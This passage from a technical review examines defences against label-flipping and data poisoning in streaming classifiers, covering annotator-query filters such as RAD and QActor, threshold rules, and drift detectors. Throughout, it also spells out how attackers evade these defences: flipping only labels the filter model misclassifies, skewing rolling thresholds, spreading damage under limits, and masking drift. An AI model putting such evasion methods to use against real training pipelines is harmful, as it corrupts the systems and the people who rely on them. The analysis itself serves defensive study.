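The annotator made a much bigger difference, but RAD Active Learning relied on it heavily. In the 2019 experiments, it sent the annotator about 35% of arriving examples at 30% noise and 39% at 40% noise. The 2021 version could cap queries at 20% of each batch and rank candidates by how much the two models' probabilities differed and how uncertain each model's prediction was. With this cap, accuracy on the cluster data at 30% noise was 90.0%, compared with 87.8% when the same number of examples was chosen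 at random.

The face recognition results from 2019 show that using a filter without an annotator can be worse than stopping training. After training on 639 clean photographs of 20 celebrities, the model was 63.6% accurate. It then learned from batches of 400 with 30% noise, using RAD Slim. With no queries to the annotator, its accuracy fell to 48.7%. Querying the annotator on 10%, 20% or 30% of each batch raised accuracy to 66.3%, 70.7% and 74.1% respectively.

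### How QActor spends its queries

*QActor* (Younesian, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) also accepts labels that match a model's prediction, but concentrates on choosing which mismatched examples to send to the annotator. For neural networks, the checking model is the classifier as it stood before the current batch, which avoids training a second one. QActor ranks the mismatched examples, queries the annotator about as many as the budget allows, and discards the rest.

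The researchers compared three rankings. "Least confident" chooses examples whose most likely class has the lowest probability. "Best versus second best" chooses those with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes. "Highest loss" chooses those whose arriving label fits the prediction worst. Suppose a picture labelled "truck" gets probabilities of 0.45 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.05 for truck. Another, labelled "cat", gets 0.97 for dog and 0.01 for cat. Best versus second best queries the picture labelled "truck", because the probabilities for cat and dog are close. Highest loss queries the one labelled "cat", because its label is almost certainly wrong.

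On CIFAR-10 at 30% noise, more than 98% of the highest-loss queries found a wrong label, compared with about 40% for the rankings based on uncertainty. But with queries on 5% of each batch, the classifier reached 76.0% accuracy using best versus second best and only 70.6% using highest loss. The share of queries that find a wrong label is therefore a poor measure of how much they improve the classifier. If the model already recognises a dog with 97% confidence, training on the annotator's answer changes it very little. With a 10% budget, however, highest loss reached 77.4%, so the best ranking depends on the budget.

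The budget can be fixed for each batch or follow the model's uncertainty. If $o_t$ is the number of queries in batch $t$ and $L_t$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model is undecided, the rule is

$$o_t = o_{t-1}\left(1-\frac{L_{t-2}-L_{t-1}}{L_{t-1}}\right)$$

up to whatever remains of the total budget. After a batch with 50 queries, a rise in entropy from 0.8 to 1.0 increases the next allowance to 60, and a fall from 1.0 to 0.8 reduces it to about 38. If entropy halves, the formula gives zero, and every later allowance is then zero as well unless the software sets a minimum. Entropy also measures only how sure the model is, not whether it is right. An attack that makes the model confidently wrong would reduce the number of queries just when the operator needs them.

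At 60% noise, the changing budget reached 73.7% accuracy and the fixed budget reached 70.7%, both with 2,000 queries in total. The changing budget allowed more queries early, while the model was still weak.

The CIFAR experiments streamed stored images with random wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the model started with 10,000 clean images and then received 40,000 in batches of 1,000, so a 5% budget meant 2,000 queries in all and a 10% budget meant 4,000. Accuracies, in per cent, were:

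| Data and noise | No defence | Filter only | 5% queries only | QActor, 5% | QActor, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 54.9 | 65.3 | 55.6 | 76.0 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 55.2 | 64.6 | 56.0 | 70.7 | 74.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | 32.1 | 4.4 | 32.1 | 39.1 | 36.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 14.5 | 4.2 | 34.0 | 37.0 | 38.4 |

At 60% noise, doubling the budget added 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100. At 30% noise, the larger budget apparently reduced performance, but the paper gives the CIFAR-10 result as 74.0% in one table and 77.7% in another, so that comparison is unreliable.

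The filter alone made the CIFAR-100 classifier almost useless. It also did badly with smaller models and few clean examples. On one set of handwritten digits with 60% noise, a support vector machine that started from 50 clean examples scored 84.9% without a defence and 70.3% with the filter. Adding five queries per batch of 50 raised the filter's score to 89.6%. With 150 clean examples at the start, the filter alone raised the score slightly, from 86.8% to 88.4%.

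### What 50 queries can settle

Suppose 1,000 two-class examples arrive, an attacker has flipped 10% of the labels, and the filter has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. The filter flags 80 poisoned examples and 45 clean ones, but the annotator has time to check only 50 of these 125.

If the operator chooses the 50 at random, about 32 will be poisoned and 18 clean. The annotator settles those, which leaves 48 poisoned and 27 clean examples flagged but unchecked. If a perfect ranking sends only poisoned examples to the annotator, 30 poisoned and 45 clean ones remain. The number of wrong labels that the classifier learns from depends on what the operator does with the remaining 75:

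| Treatment of the unchecked 75 | No queries at all | 50 random queries | 50 queries, all on poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 20 wrong, 45 clean lost | 20 wrong, 27 clean lost | 20 wrong, 45 clean lost |
| Relabel | 65 wrong | 47 wrong | 65 wrong |
| Keep as they arrived | 100 wrong | 68 wrong | 50 wrong |

(In the column without queries, the treatment applies to all 125.)

If the operator relabels the examples not sent to the annotator, sending only poisoned examples achieves nothing, because the defence would have corrected those labels anyway. The useful queries are those that stop the defence from wrongly changing a clean label. If the operator keeps the remaining labels as they arrived, every query should go to a label that was probably flipped. If the operator rejects the remaining examples, queries recover examples for training but don't reduce the number of wrong labels.

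In every case, 20 flips are among the 875 examples that the filter never flagged, so even 125 queries on the flagged examples wouldn't find them. Checking unflagged examples at random would take about 44 queries per flip found.

### Flips that match the model's mistakes

The RAD and QActor studies mainly tested random label noise. The 2021 RAD paper also used different proportions of men and women in the clean photographs and the stream, and described this as resisting another type of attack, but the wrong labels were still random. None of these studies tested an attacker who chose which labels to flip in order to get past the filter.

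An attacker who knows the label model's predictions could easily evade the filter. For example, if the label model is 90% accurate on 1,000 two-class examples, the attacker can flip the labels of exactly the 100 it gets wrong, so that all 1,000 labels match its predictions. The filter then flags nothing, the annotator receives no queries, and both models retrain on 100 wrong labels that reinforce their existing errors. If the attacker had flipped 100 labels at random, the filter would have caught about 90.

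A less informed attacker could flip labels near the boundary between the classes, where models make more mistakes. If the label model is right about only 60% of these examples, 40% of the flips there will pass the filter. Correct labels usually undo such flips quickly, but the filter removes much of this protection because it also discards correct labels wherever the label model is wrong.

*Active Learning for Noisy Data Streams Using Weak and Strong Labelers* (Younesian, Epema and Chen, 2020) proposes a more permissive filter as part of a system called DuoLab. The filter accepts a label that matches either of the model's two most likely classes. With 100 classes, this keeps many correct labels that a stricter filter would reject, but it also accepts a dog labelled "cat" if "cat" is the model's second choice. With two classes, it would accept every flipped label because both classes are always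 in the model's top two.

*QActor* (Younesian, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) revises the query system and has a related weakness. It works in repeated rounds on a fixed dataset, again with random wrong labels. With a budget of ten queries, it takes the 20 flagged examples with the most uncertain predictions and queries the ten whose labels fit worst. It then trains on the other ten with their labels unchanged. In a two-class problem, these unchecked ten are always the flagged examples closest to the decision boundary. The paper supports the split with a theorem that wrong labels fit worse on average, but the theorem assumes uniform noise, and an attacker who chooses plausible wrong labels violates that assumption.

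Reserving some queries for unflagged examples would help. In the attack on the model's mistakes, checking 50 of the 1,000 examples at random would find about five flipped labels, while querying only disagreements would find none.

### How much trusted data is enough

RAD started with a large clean set of 6,000 examples, equal to 10% of the cluster data and 18% of the thermostat data. Zhao and colleagues tried sizes from 100 upwards, and basic RAD and RAD Voting improved as the clean set grew. On the thermostat data in the 2021 paper, 2,000 clean examples brought both within five points of a filter that made no mistakes. RAD Active Learning depended very little on the size of the clean set, because the annotator supplied labels that differed from a weak model's predictions.

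The label model doesn't have to keep retraining. Zhao and colleagues compared RAD with an earlier intrusion detection system that trains its label model once, on the clean initial data, and then freezes it. The earlier system scored less than two points below RAD at both noise levels on both datasets, and some of that gap came from RAD's combined predictions. Like fixed centroids, a frozen model is safe from later false labels but goes out of date.

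*SAGE* suggests that a defender may need far fewer trusted examples if some of them are known to be poisoned. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cleaned fixed image collections using a verified set of just 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, and two poisoned ones. Earlier defences that they cite assume between 100 and 10,000 verified clean examples. SAGE first trains a network on a different image collection to recognise similar pictures. It then gives each image $i$ a suspicion score, which is an average over the verified examples $j$:

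$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and $\tau$ controls how much the most similar examples dominate. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5.

Against three attacks designed to get one chosen image misclassified, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean, but the loss was small because SAGE removed no more than 2% of the data in total. Picking the verified clean images at random instead of evenly across classes raised the number of clean images removed from around 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

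These attackers altered the images and left the labels correct. SAGE's score depends only on the image, so it would give a picture of a dog the same score whether the label was "dog" or "cat". To detect label flips, the comparison would have to include the label. The figure of 22 also leaves out the work of finding two poisoned images. With 1% of the data poisoned, a perfect inspector choosing images at random would need to check about 200 to find two.

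Han and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose features had been changed but whose labels were correct. The same work found that one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones could make a detector worse than guessing. A dog labelled "cat" should be much easier to spot, but an expert may need some time to confirm that a malware sample is mislabelled.

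### The annotator's cost and honesty

RAD's annotator queries would be very expensive at the scale of malware detection. With 560,000 new samples a day, querying 35% of them would require 196,000 expert decisions a day, and querying 5% would still require 28,000.

DuoLab tries to cut the cost with a cheaper annotator who only answers yes or no. It suggests the model's most likely class, then the next, until the annotator says yes or the system reaches its limit. It consults the expert mainly when the model is unreliable or undecided. With two classes, a single yes-or-no answer settles the label, so the expert's only advantage would be accuracy. But DuoLab assumes that both annotators are always right, as RAD and QActor assume of their single annotator. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) drops that assumption for the cheaper annotator, such as a junior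 doctor who sometimes mislabels a medical image, but its method still learns to match the expert.

In the example with 50 queries and rejection of the rest, an annotator who makes random mistakes 10% of the time would add five wrong labels to the 20 that the filter missed, and one working for the attacker could add 50. RAD and QActor would train on all of them, because neither checks the annotator's answers. An operator could catch a dishonest or careless annotator by including some examples whose labels are already known, but this would leave fewer queries for the doubtful examples.

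## How the suspicion threshold is set

Choosing a suspicion threshold involves a trade-off, because a stricter one raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. To balance the two, a defender would need to know how the scores of poisoned and clean examples differ. Nobody can observe this directly in a live stream, so each common rule relies on a substitute:

| Rule | What the defender needs | How an attacker can get round it |
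|---|---|---|
| Assumed poisoning level | The attacker's share of the stream | Poison more or less than the defender assumes |
| Rolling average of recent scores | A window of recent scores | Send a few extreme scores to raise the average |
| Standardised score | The average and spread of the scores | Send enough poison to widen the spread |
| Fixed probability | A model with accurate probabilities | Keep the model's confidence low |
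| Percentile of scores on trusted data | A trusted set that resembles the current stream | Stay just inside the limit |
| One threshold per class | Enough reliable examples of every class | Target a rare class, where few examples set the threshold |

### Assuming a poisoning level

Some defences flag a fixed share of the examples, which amounts to assuming a poisoning level. Take a rule that flags the top 10% of scores in a window of 1,000 examples, and suppose that every poisoned example outscores every clean one. The ranking is then perfect, so all the errors come from the threshold:

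| Poisoning level | Poisoned, flagged | Poisoned, missed | Clean, flagged | Share of clean flagged | Wrong labels after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.0% | 100 |
| 2% | 20 | 0 | 80 | 8.2% | 80 |
| 5% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 5.3% | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

When the true poisoning level is 10%, as the rule assumes, it flags every poisoned example and no clean ones. At 2% it also flags 8.2% of the clean examples, and at 20% it misses half of the poisoned ones. The last column assumes two classes and a defence that relabels everything it flags. At a poisoning level of 2%, this turns 20 wrong labels into 80. Relabelling reduces the number of wrong labels only if the true level is above 5%, half the assumed level. A real defence would do worse because the scores of clean and poisoned examples overlap in practice.

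An attacker who knows the quota can fill it with 100 crude flips that have very high scores, so that any subtler flips in the same window pass. If the attacker sends nothing, the defence still flags 10% of the clean data. An annotator could estimate the poisoning level by checking a random sample, but if 20 of 400 labels are false, the true level could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The attacker can also change the poisoning level the next day.

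Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that defenders can't realistically know the poisoning level in advance. They studied regression, where the label is a number instead of a class, and used fixed datasets, not a stream. The attacker chose both features and labels to do harm, and poisoned between 0% and 45% of the training data. Most of the existing defences needed a preset number of points to reject, so the researchers made them reject 40% at every poisoning level. When 10% of the data is poisoned, this discards a third of the clean points even if the defence ranks every poisoned point as more suspicious than every clean one.

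The attack balanced damage against the risk of detection. Against its stealthiest version, most of the defences produced a worse model than no defence. Some of this harm may come from the 40% setting, because discarding so much clean data harms the model whatever the poison looks like. But even when TRIM, a defence that repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors, was given the true number of poisoned points in a synthetic test, it began to miss some at a poisoning level of about 24%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think that by then the poison has pulled the model so far that clean points can have larger errors than poisoned ones.

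The BayesClean defence doesn't assume a poisoning level. It fits a Bayesian linear regression and accepts labels close to the prediction, using the prediction's standard deviation to set how close they must be. Poisoned data that conflicts with the clean data increases the standard deviation, so the accepted band widens during an attack. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences once poisoning passed 20% to 30%.

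BayesClean still requires someone to choose the band's width. The experiments used half a standard deviation. If the band extends that far on both sides of the prediction, it would contain only 38% of normally distributed labels, so BayesClean may also discard a lot of clean data.

These results apply only partly to classifiers. An attacker can shift a numerical label slightly and keep it close to the clean labels, but can't partly flip a two-class label. To make a flip less noticeable, the attacker has to pick a different example, such as one near the boundary between the classes.

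### Thresholds that follow recent scores

Seetharaman and colleagues compared each example's influence with the average over a window of recent examples. Setting the threshold this way requires no trusted data, and the threshold adjusts automatically when scores rise or fall. But a single extreme value can shift an average substantially. If 100 recent scores average 1, replacing a typical one with a score of 101 doubles the average but barely moves the median. An attacker could therefore send one conspicuous example to raise the threshold for the label flips that follow.

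Leaving flagged scores out of the average would also stop this trick, but the threshold then has to be higher than the average itself. Otherwise the defence averages only below-average scores each time, and the threshold keeps falling until almost nothing passes. Suppose the threshold is $m$ times the average, and all clean examples pass, with an average score of $c$. The attacker supplies a share $p$ of the examples, each scoring just under the threshold. The average $A$ then settles at

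$$A = (1-p)\,c + p\,mA, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = \frac{1-p}{1-mp}\,c$$

With $m = 2$ and $p = 0.1$, the attacker raises the threshold by only 12.5%. With $m = 5$ and the same $p$, the rise is 80%. If the attacker then doubles $p$ to 0.2, the threshold grows without limit.

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, flagged examples whose scores were at least 2.25 standard deviations above the average. Their classifier sorted safety messages between vehicles into harmless and malicious ones. The vehicles trained it by federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and shares only its updated model. The attacker overwrote features in 10% of the harmless messages with extreme values typical of malicious ones and left the labels unchanged.

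The defence examined only messages with the label "harmless". It combined five signs of trouble:

- closeness to the average malicious message
- the number of features with extreme values
- the share of malicious messages among the 11 nearest neighbours
- the model's loss
- the number of near-identical copies

The defence relabelled the highest-scoring flagged messages as malicious, up to a budget, and could remove others. Such a budget also limits false corrections, however badly the threshold fits. Without the defence, the attack became more successful as more vehicles were compromised. The defence kept the attack's success low and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered messages. Sagduyu and colleagues ran the defence once per vehicle, before training, so they didn't test it on a stream. The attack also left repeated patterns in the data, which one of the defence's five signs was designed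 to detect.

If the average and standard deviation are calculated from data that includes the poison, a rule of this kind can catch only a limited amount of it. Suppose clean scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every poisoned example scores 5. The standardised score of the poison is 4.0 at a poisoning level of 2%, 2.5 at 10% and 2.1 at 15%, so at 15% a threshold of 2.25 misses all of it. The rule wouldn't do much better if the poison scored far higher, because in any set of numbers at most a share $1/(1+k^2)$ can lie $k$ or more standard deviations above the average. For $k = 2.25$ that share is 16.5%, and if the attacker poisons more of the data than this, some poison passes however high it scores. Calculating the average and standard deviation from trusted data removes this limit.

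### Fixed limits and separate classes

A fixed probability threshold doesn't depend on the other scores in the window, so extreme examples can't shift it directly. Collinge and colleagues' rule skips labels with a probability below 0.1. With two classes, it acts only when the model is more than 90% confident in the other class. If the model's probabilities are accurate, fewer than 10% of those predictions are wrong, so the rule flags fewer than 10% of clean labels at any poisoning level. This limit doesn't hold for an overconfident model. If the model is 95% confident on a group of examples but only 80% of its predictions are correct, the rule flags 20% of their clean labels.

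An attacker can also weaken the rule by flipping labels before the filter starts. Flipping 20% of labels at random keeps the model's confidence at around 80%, so flipped labels pass the filter until a long enough run of clean labels raises that confidence above 90%.

A defender with a trusted set can score its examples and set the threshold at a percentile of those scores, such as the 95th, so that about 5% of clean examples score above it. The attacker can't move this threshold, but it becomes unreliable if the stream changes. It is also imprecise when the trusted set is small. With 100 trusted examples, the 95th percentile depends on the few highest scores, and the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. With 1,000 examples, the plausible range is 3.8% to 6.5%.

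A single threshold can also treat the classes very differently. Suppose 5% of the clean examples are malicious, and the filter flags 2% of the harmless ones and 62% of the malicious ones. The overall false-alarm rate is only 5%, yet the model loses most of what it could learn about the rare class. Collinge and colleagues recommend a separate mechanism for each class, which would prevent this.

The disadvantage of setting a separate threshold for each class is that fewer examples determine each one. Suppose the defender flags the top 5% of recent scores in each class, and those scores come from 950 clean harmless examples and 50 clean malicious ones. An attacker needs about 50 high-scoring examples labelled "harmless" to push that class's threshold above every clean score, but only three labelled "malicious" to do the same in the malicious class.

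### When a threshold makes an attack impossible

For some filters, we can prove whether a given threshold stops an attack. Wang and colleagues did this in 2019 for logistic regression trained by online gradient descent. In their model, the attacker knows the filter and wants the final weights to reach a chosen target. The attacker can insert any combination of features and label that the filter accepts, but can't alter the defender's trusted set.

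Reversing an example's features has the same effect as flipping its label, so the proofs can rewrite every accepted example with the label +1. Each update then adds a positive multiple of an accepted example to the weights. Whether the attacker succeeds depends on the direction from the model's weights to the target:

- The attack is fast if the filter accepts every sufficiently short example that points from the weights learned on clean data towards the target. The attacker can then take smaller and smaller steps. The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.
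- The attack is impossible if all the accepted examples fit inside a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains no point in the direction from the initial weights to the target. Adding up examples from such a region can never give a sum in that direction, so no number of examples is enough.

Between these extremes, the attack may be fast, slow or impossible. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight that the attacker wants to move from 0.5 to 1, at a learning rate of 1. An attacker who can choose any feature value needs only one example, with a value of about 1.63. If the filter accepts only a value of 10, the attacker needs at least 8 examples, and if it accepts only 20, at least 551. Larger values require more examples here because the model already classifies them confidently and barely learns from them.

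The theorems show how strict the threshold must be in real filters. A limit on the norm always permits fast attacks. A limit on the distance to the centroid permits them if it exceeds the distance from the origin, where every feature is zero, to the nearer centroid. The slab filter permits them if it would accept the origin with either label.

In the earlier slab example, with centroids at (3, 1) and (−1, −1), the origin scores 14 with a positive label and 6 with a negative one. The threshold of 10 therefore permits fast attacks, even though it separated the correct label from the flipped one at (2, 2). With a threshold of 6 or less, no accepted example can push the weights the wrong way along the line between the centroids, so an attacker whose target lies in that direction can't reach it.

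The impossibility results also apply to an attacker who only flips labels, because that attacker has fewer options. This attacker can't use the fast attacks, because they require crafted features. If the attacker can't reach one set of target weights, it may still be able to reach others that also classify badly.

The general theorem also applies when an annotator labels everything the attacker submits, so the attacker controls only the features. Wang and colleagues didn't test this defence because they had no suitable way to label new examples in their datasets.

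### Why the learning task matters

A filter that permits fast attacks doesn't always lead to many errors while the stream is running. Wang and colleagues proved this by comparing two tasks with the same learning rate, norm limit (1) and attacker, who could add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

In the easy-to-learn task, the single feature is always +1 or −1, and the label matches its sign. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. One poisoned example can push a correct model's weight no lower than −0.5, and one clean example then brings it back above zero, so the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every error.

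The difficult task has 10,000 features. Each clean example has a value of +1 or −1 for one of them and zero for the rest, and the label again matches the sign. With a probability above 99%, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. Each clean example gives information about only one weight, while a poisoned example can contain small values for 1,000 features and lower 1,000 weights at once without exceeding the norm limit. This attack depends on crafted features, because an attacker who could only flip the labels of arriving examples would affect only one weight per flip.

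### Testing different thresholds

Wang and colleagues then tested three filters on streams drawn from stored datasets:

| Task | Features | Clean examples reserved for the defence | Stream length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 100 | 400 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 784 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST, bag or sandal | 784 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| IMDB film reviews | 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The attacker supplied 10% of the examples, at random positions in the stream, and chose both their features and labels to be harmful. For each filter, the researchers tried five thresholds, which kept 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the clean examples. They measured errors on clean examples over the whole stream.

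The error rate was mostly lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter thresholds slowed learning by discarding too much clean data, and looser ones allowed fast poisoning. The slab filter did best on all four datasets, and the centroid filter beat the norm filter on every dataset except IMDB.

The differences between datasets were consistent with the comparison of easy and difficult tasks. Error was lowest on the breast cancer data and highest on IMDB, where attacks on the weaker filters caused more errors than there were poisoned examples. When the attacker supplied 20% of the stream, the error rate was still low with the slab filter but high with the norm filter.

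In a separate experiment, the attacker added between 80 and 200 examples at the end of the stream to steer the final weights. The slab filter could stop all the attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. A higher learning rate helped attackers at thresholds where the theory predicts fast attacks, but not where it predicts they are impossible.

These thresholds were percentiles of the clean examples' scores in the stream, but a real defender wouldn't know which examples were clean and would have to estimate the thresholds, imprecisely, from a trusted set. The results also cover only rejection. In a stream of 1,000 examples with 100 poisoned, a filter that keeps 70% of the clean examples still leaves 630 of them for the model to learn from. Relabelling at the same threshold would give wrong labels to the other 270, so a threshold that works well for rejection may be much too strict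 for relabelling.

### Attacks that stay under the threshold

Most threshold rules judge each example separately, so an attacker can spread the damage over many examples that each look acceptable. Pang, Yang and colleagues developed a two-stage attack of this kind in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021). First, small changes to the arriving data make the model unusually sensitive to a particular later batch while keeping accuracy within its normal range. When that batch arrives, a single update does far more damage than it would to an unprepared model. The final batch can even be clean. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) explains that spreading the effect over many model states avoids conspicuous changes to individual examples.

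The attacker in the online-learning tests altered images slightly and left their labels correct. The researchers simulated a stream from stored images and trained the model on clean data before the attack. On CIFAR-10, a clean batch raised an unprepared model's accuracy from 83.4% to 84.1%, but lowered a prepared model's accuracy from 80.9% to 76.9%. Poisoning the final batch as well caused larger drops, of up to 12.0 points. The 12.0-point drop also required a change to the learner's momentum setting, which an attacker who supplies only data couldn't make. Without that change, the largest drop in the same set of tests was 11.0 points.

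In those tests, the attacker altered every image during the preparation stage. When the attacker could alter only 10% of each batch, the final drop was 2.2 points if the poisoned batch was fixed and 6.2 points if the attacker kept refining it during preparation.

Pang and colleagues also tested whether four anomaly detectors, which measured how far an image's features were from those of normal training images, could detect the altered images. Images from the preparation stage looked less unusual than images from an ordinary one-step attack with the same limit on the changes. A threshold strict enough to catch them would therefore flag more clean images.

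The most dramatic results come from a simulation of federated learning, where the attacker altered the updates that devices sent to the shared model. This gives far more control than changing labels does. The defence was gradient clipping, which shortens any update above a set length. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the final update, in per cent:

| Limit on update length | Unprepared model, poisoned final update | Prepared model, clean final update |
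|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 21.7 |
| 10 | 72.1 | 27.7 |
| 1 | 83.4 | 69.5 |
| 0.1 | 83.7 | 81.0 |

Pang and colleagues report that with a clipping limit of 10, the prepared model's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 27.7% in one update. The same limit protected much better against the one-step attack. A limit of 0.1 largely stopped both attacks, but clipping this tightly also slows ordinary learning.

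None of these tests used false labels, so they don't measure how well a label-only attacker could do the same thing. Such an attacker would have to choose flips whose scores stay below the threshold. A defender could look for an excess of mildly suspicious labels. For example, about 200 of 1,000 clean examples should score above the 80th percentile of trusted scores, give or take 25. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 are flips with scores between the 80th and 95th percentiles. A threshold at the 95th percentile would miss every flip, but the expected count above the 80th percentile would rise to 248. A genuine change in the data could also raise the count.

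## Telling poisoning from a genuine change in the data

Suppose an online marketplace that sorts new listings with a streaming classifier moves smartwatches from "watches" to "electronics". Of the 1,000 listings that arrive each day, 60 are smartwatches. Sellers follow the new rule and label all 60 as electronics, while the classifier still gives "watches" a probability of 95% for each. If the rule had not changed, an attacker could put the same label on the same 60 listings to get them misfiled, and the first day's data would be identical.

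A defence that rejects labels with a probability below 0.1 learns from none of the 60, whether they are poisoned or reflect a real change. If the change is real, the classifier therefore keeps misfiling 60 listings a day. A defence that relabels them does no better after a real change, because it makes 60 false corrections a day and trains the model on the old rule. If the defence accepts the new labels, the model soon adapts to a real change, but an attacker can teach it any rule by sending enough consistent labels.

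### How drift detectors raise an alarm

Many stream learners rely on a drift detector, a separate program that usually monitors the classifier's errors, to decide whether the data has genuinely changed. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes the usual two-stage process. When the detector issues a warning, the system starts storing recent examples and trains a new classifier on them in the background. If the detector then signals drift, the new classifier replaces the old one.

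The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the share of predictions that disagree with the arriving labels, $e_t$, and its standard deviation, $s_t=\sqrt{e_t(1-e_t)/t}$. In its standard form, it records both values at the point where their sum was lowest, and raises an alarm when

$$e_t + s_t \ge e_{\min} + 3\,s_{\min}$$

The warning threshold uses 2 standard deviations instead of 3. Suppose the error rate is 5% over the first 1,000 examples, and an attacker then starts flipping 10% of labels at random. The recorded error rate among new examples rises to 14%, even though the classifier is as good as before. DDM gives a warning after about 80 more examples and an alarm after about 180, of which about 18 have flipped labels. The system then replaces a model trained on 1,000 clean examples with one trained on the roughly 100 examples that arrived after the warning, about ten of them flipped.

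The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) measures the distance between consecutive errors and raises an alarm when errors come much closer together. In the same attack, the average distance falls from 20 examples to 7. Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent results, splits it into an older and a newer part, and signals drift when their averages differ by more than a threshold. When these detectors monitor errors, an attacker can alter their input by changing labels.

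An attacker who can change labels can also hide a real change in the data. Suppose a classifier has a 5% error rate, and a change makes it wrong about another 10% of examples. With clean labels, DDM raises an alarm after about 160 examples. If the attacker puts the old label back on half of the affected examples, the alarm takes about 390. If the attacker does this to all of them, the recorded error rate stays at 5%, so the change triggers no alarm.

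Random flips can also delay an alarm if they are present from the start. With 20% of labels flipped, the recorded error rate begins at 23%, and the same change raises it by 6 points instead of 10. DDM then needs about 1,000 examples to raise the alarm.

A drift detector can miss drift even when there are no false labels. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a stream to drift without being detected by common schemes, and shows how to construct such streams. The number of alarms is also a poor sign of poisoning. Nwokoye and colleagues counted 13 alarms from the drift detector EDDM for a Hoeffding tree with clean labels, and the same number with 40% of labels replaced at random.

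### Two kinds of adversarial drift

Korycki and Krawczyk (2023) use the term "adversarial concept drift" for a change that an attacker injects into a stream, and they divide it into two kinds.

In an instance-based attack, the attacker corrupts separate examples by flipping their labels or altering their features. These examples can come from many sources, which makes them harder to notice. They may slow adaptation by making the old pattern appear to still hold, or make the classifier fit noise. Scattered flips cause false alarms in the DDM example because they begin suddenly, although Korycki and Krawczyk say that instance-based attacks don't cause them.

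In a concept-based attack, the poisoned examples form a coherent group, much as examples from a real new pattern would. The attacker needs to know more about the data, but filters that look for isolated odd examples won't catch the attack. The attacker can make the classifier adapt to a pattern that doesn't exist, or reinforce the old pattern so that the classifier misses a real change. In the marketplace, an attacker could do this with labels alone by giving all the smartwatches the same false label.

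Poisoned examples can waste an annotator's time because they look new and informative, so a system that chooses which labels to query will tend to choose them. Even if the annotator recognises every one, the operator has still used part of the labelling budget on them.

### A detector that learns what the stream looks like

Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector, RRBM-DD, uses a restricted Boltzmann machine. This is a neural network that compresses each example into a layer of hidden units and then tries to reconstruct the example from them. The detector works as follows:

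1. Feed in an example's features $x$ and its label, and reconstruct both.
2. Calculate the reconstruction error:

$$R=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\tilde{x}_i)^2+\sum_k (y_k-\tilde{y}_k)^2}$$

3. Average this error over a mini-batch of 25 to 100 examples.
4. Fit a line to the averages from recent mini-batches to get their trend.
5. Test whether the previous trend helps to predict the new one (a Granger causality test). If it doesn't, raise a drift alarm.

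Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the reconstructed value of feature $i$, $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and $\tilde{y}_k$ is the reconstructed probability of class $k$. Suppose the squared feature errors add up to 0.09 and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9. With two classes, $R$ is 0.33 for the correct label and 1.31 for a flipped one. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the hidden units also depend on the arriving label. If 10% of the labels in a batch were flipped, the average $R$ would rise to about 0.43. A real change in the data can also raise the average, so the reconstruction error alone doesn't distinguish it from poisoning.

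RRBM-DD adds two protections to keep poisoned examples from distorting what the network learns. The first is a robust gradient, which reduces the influence of extreme examples on each update. Suppose nine examples in a batch of ten would each move a weight by +0.1, and a poisoned one would move it by −2. The ordinary average is −0.11, so one example reverses the step. The median is still +0.1, and a robust average stays close to that. (As printed, the paper's formula multiplies the batch's contribution by an estimate of its typical classification loss. A batch without errors would then contribute nothing, so the software probably did something slightly different.)

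But a robust average also gives little weight to the first examples of a genuine change. If one example in ten follows a new pattern, the median barely moves, just as it would if those labels had been flipped. Once six in ten follow the pattern, the median shifts to match them, whether they are genuine or not. Korycki and Krawczyk accept this because they assume that real drift becomes more common as the stream continues, while attacks come periodically and make up a small share of the data.

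The second protection changes the network's energy function, a formula that gives low values to combinations of features, hidden units and labels that the network considers likely. The new version adds a model of noise and a gate $g_i$ for each feature. One of the added terms is

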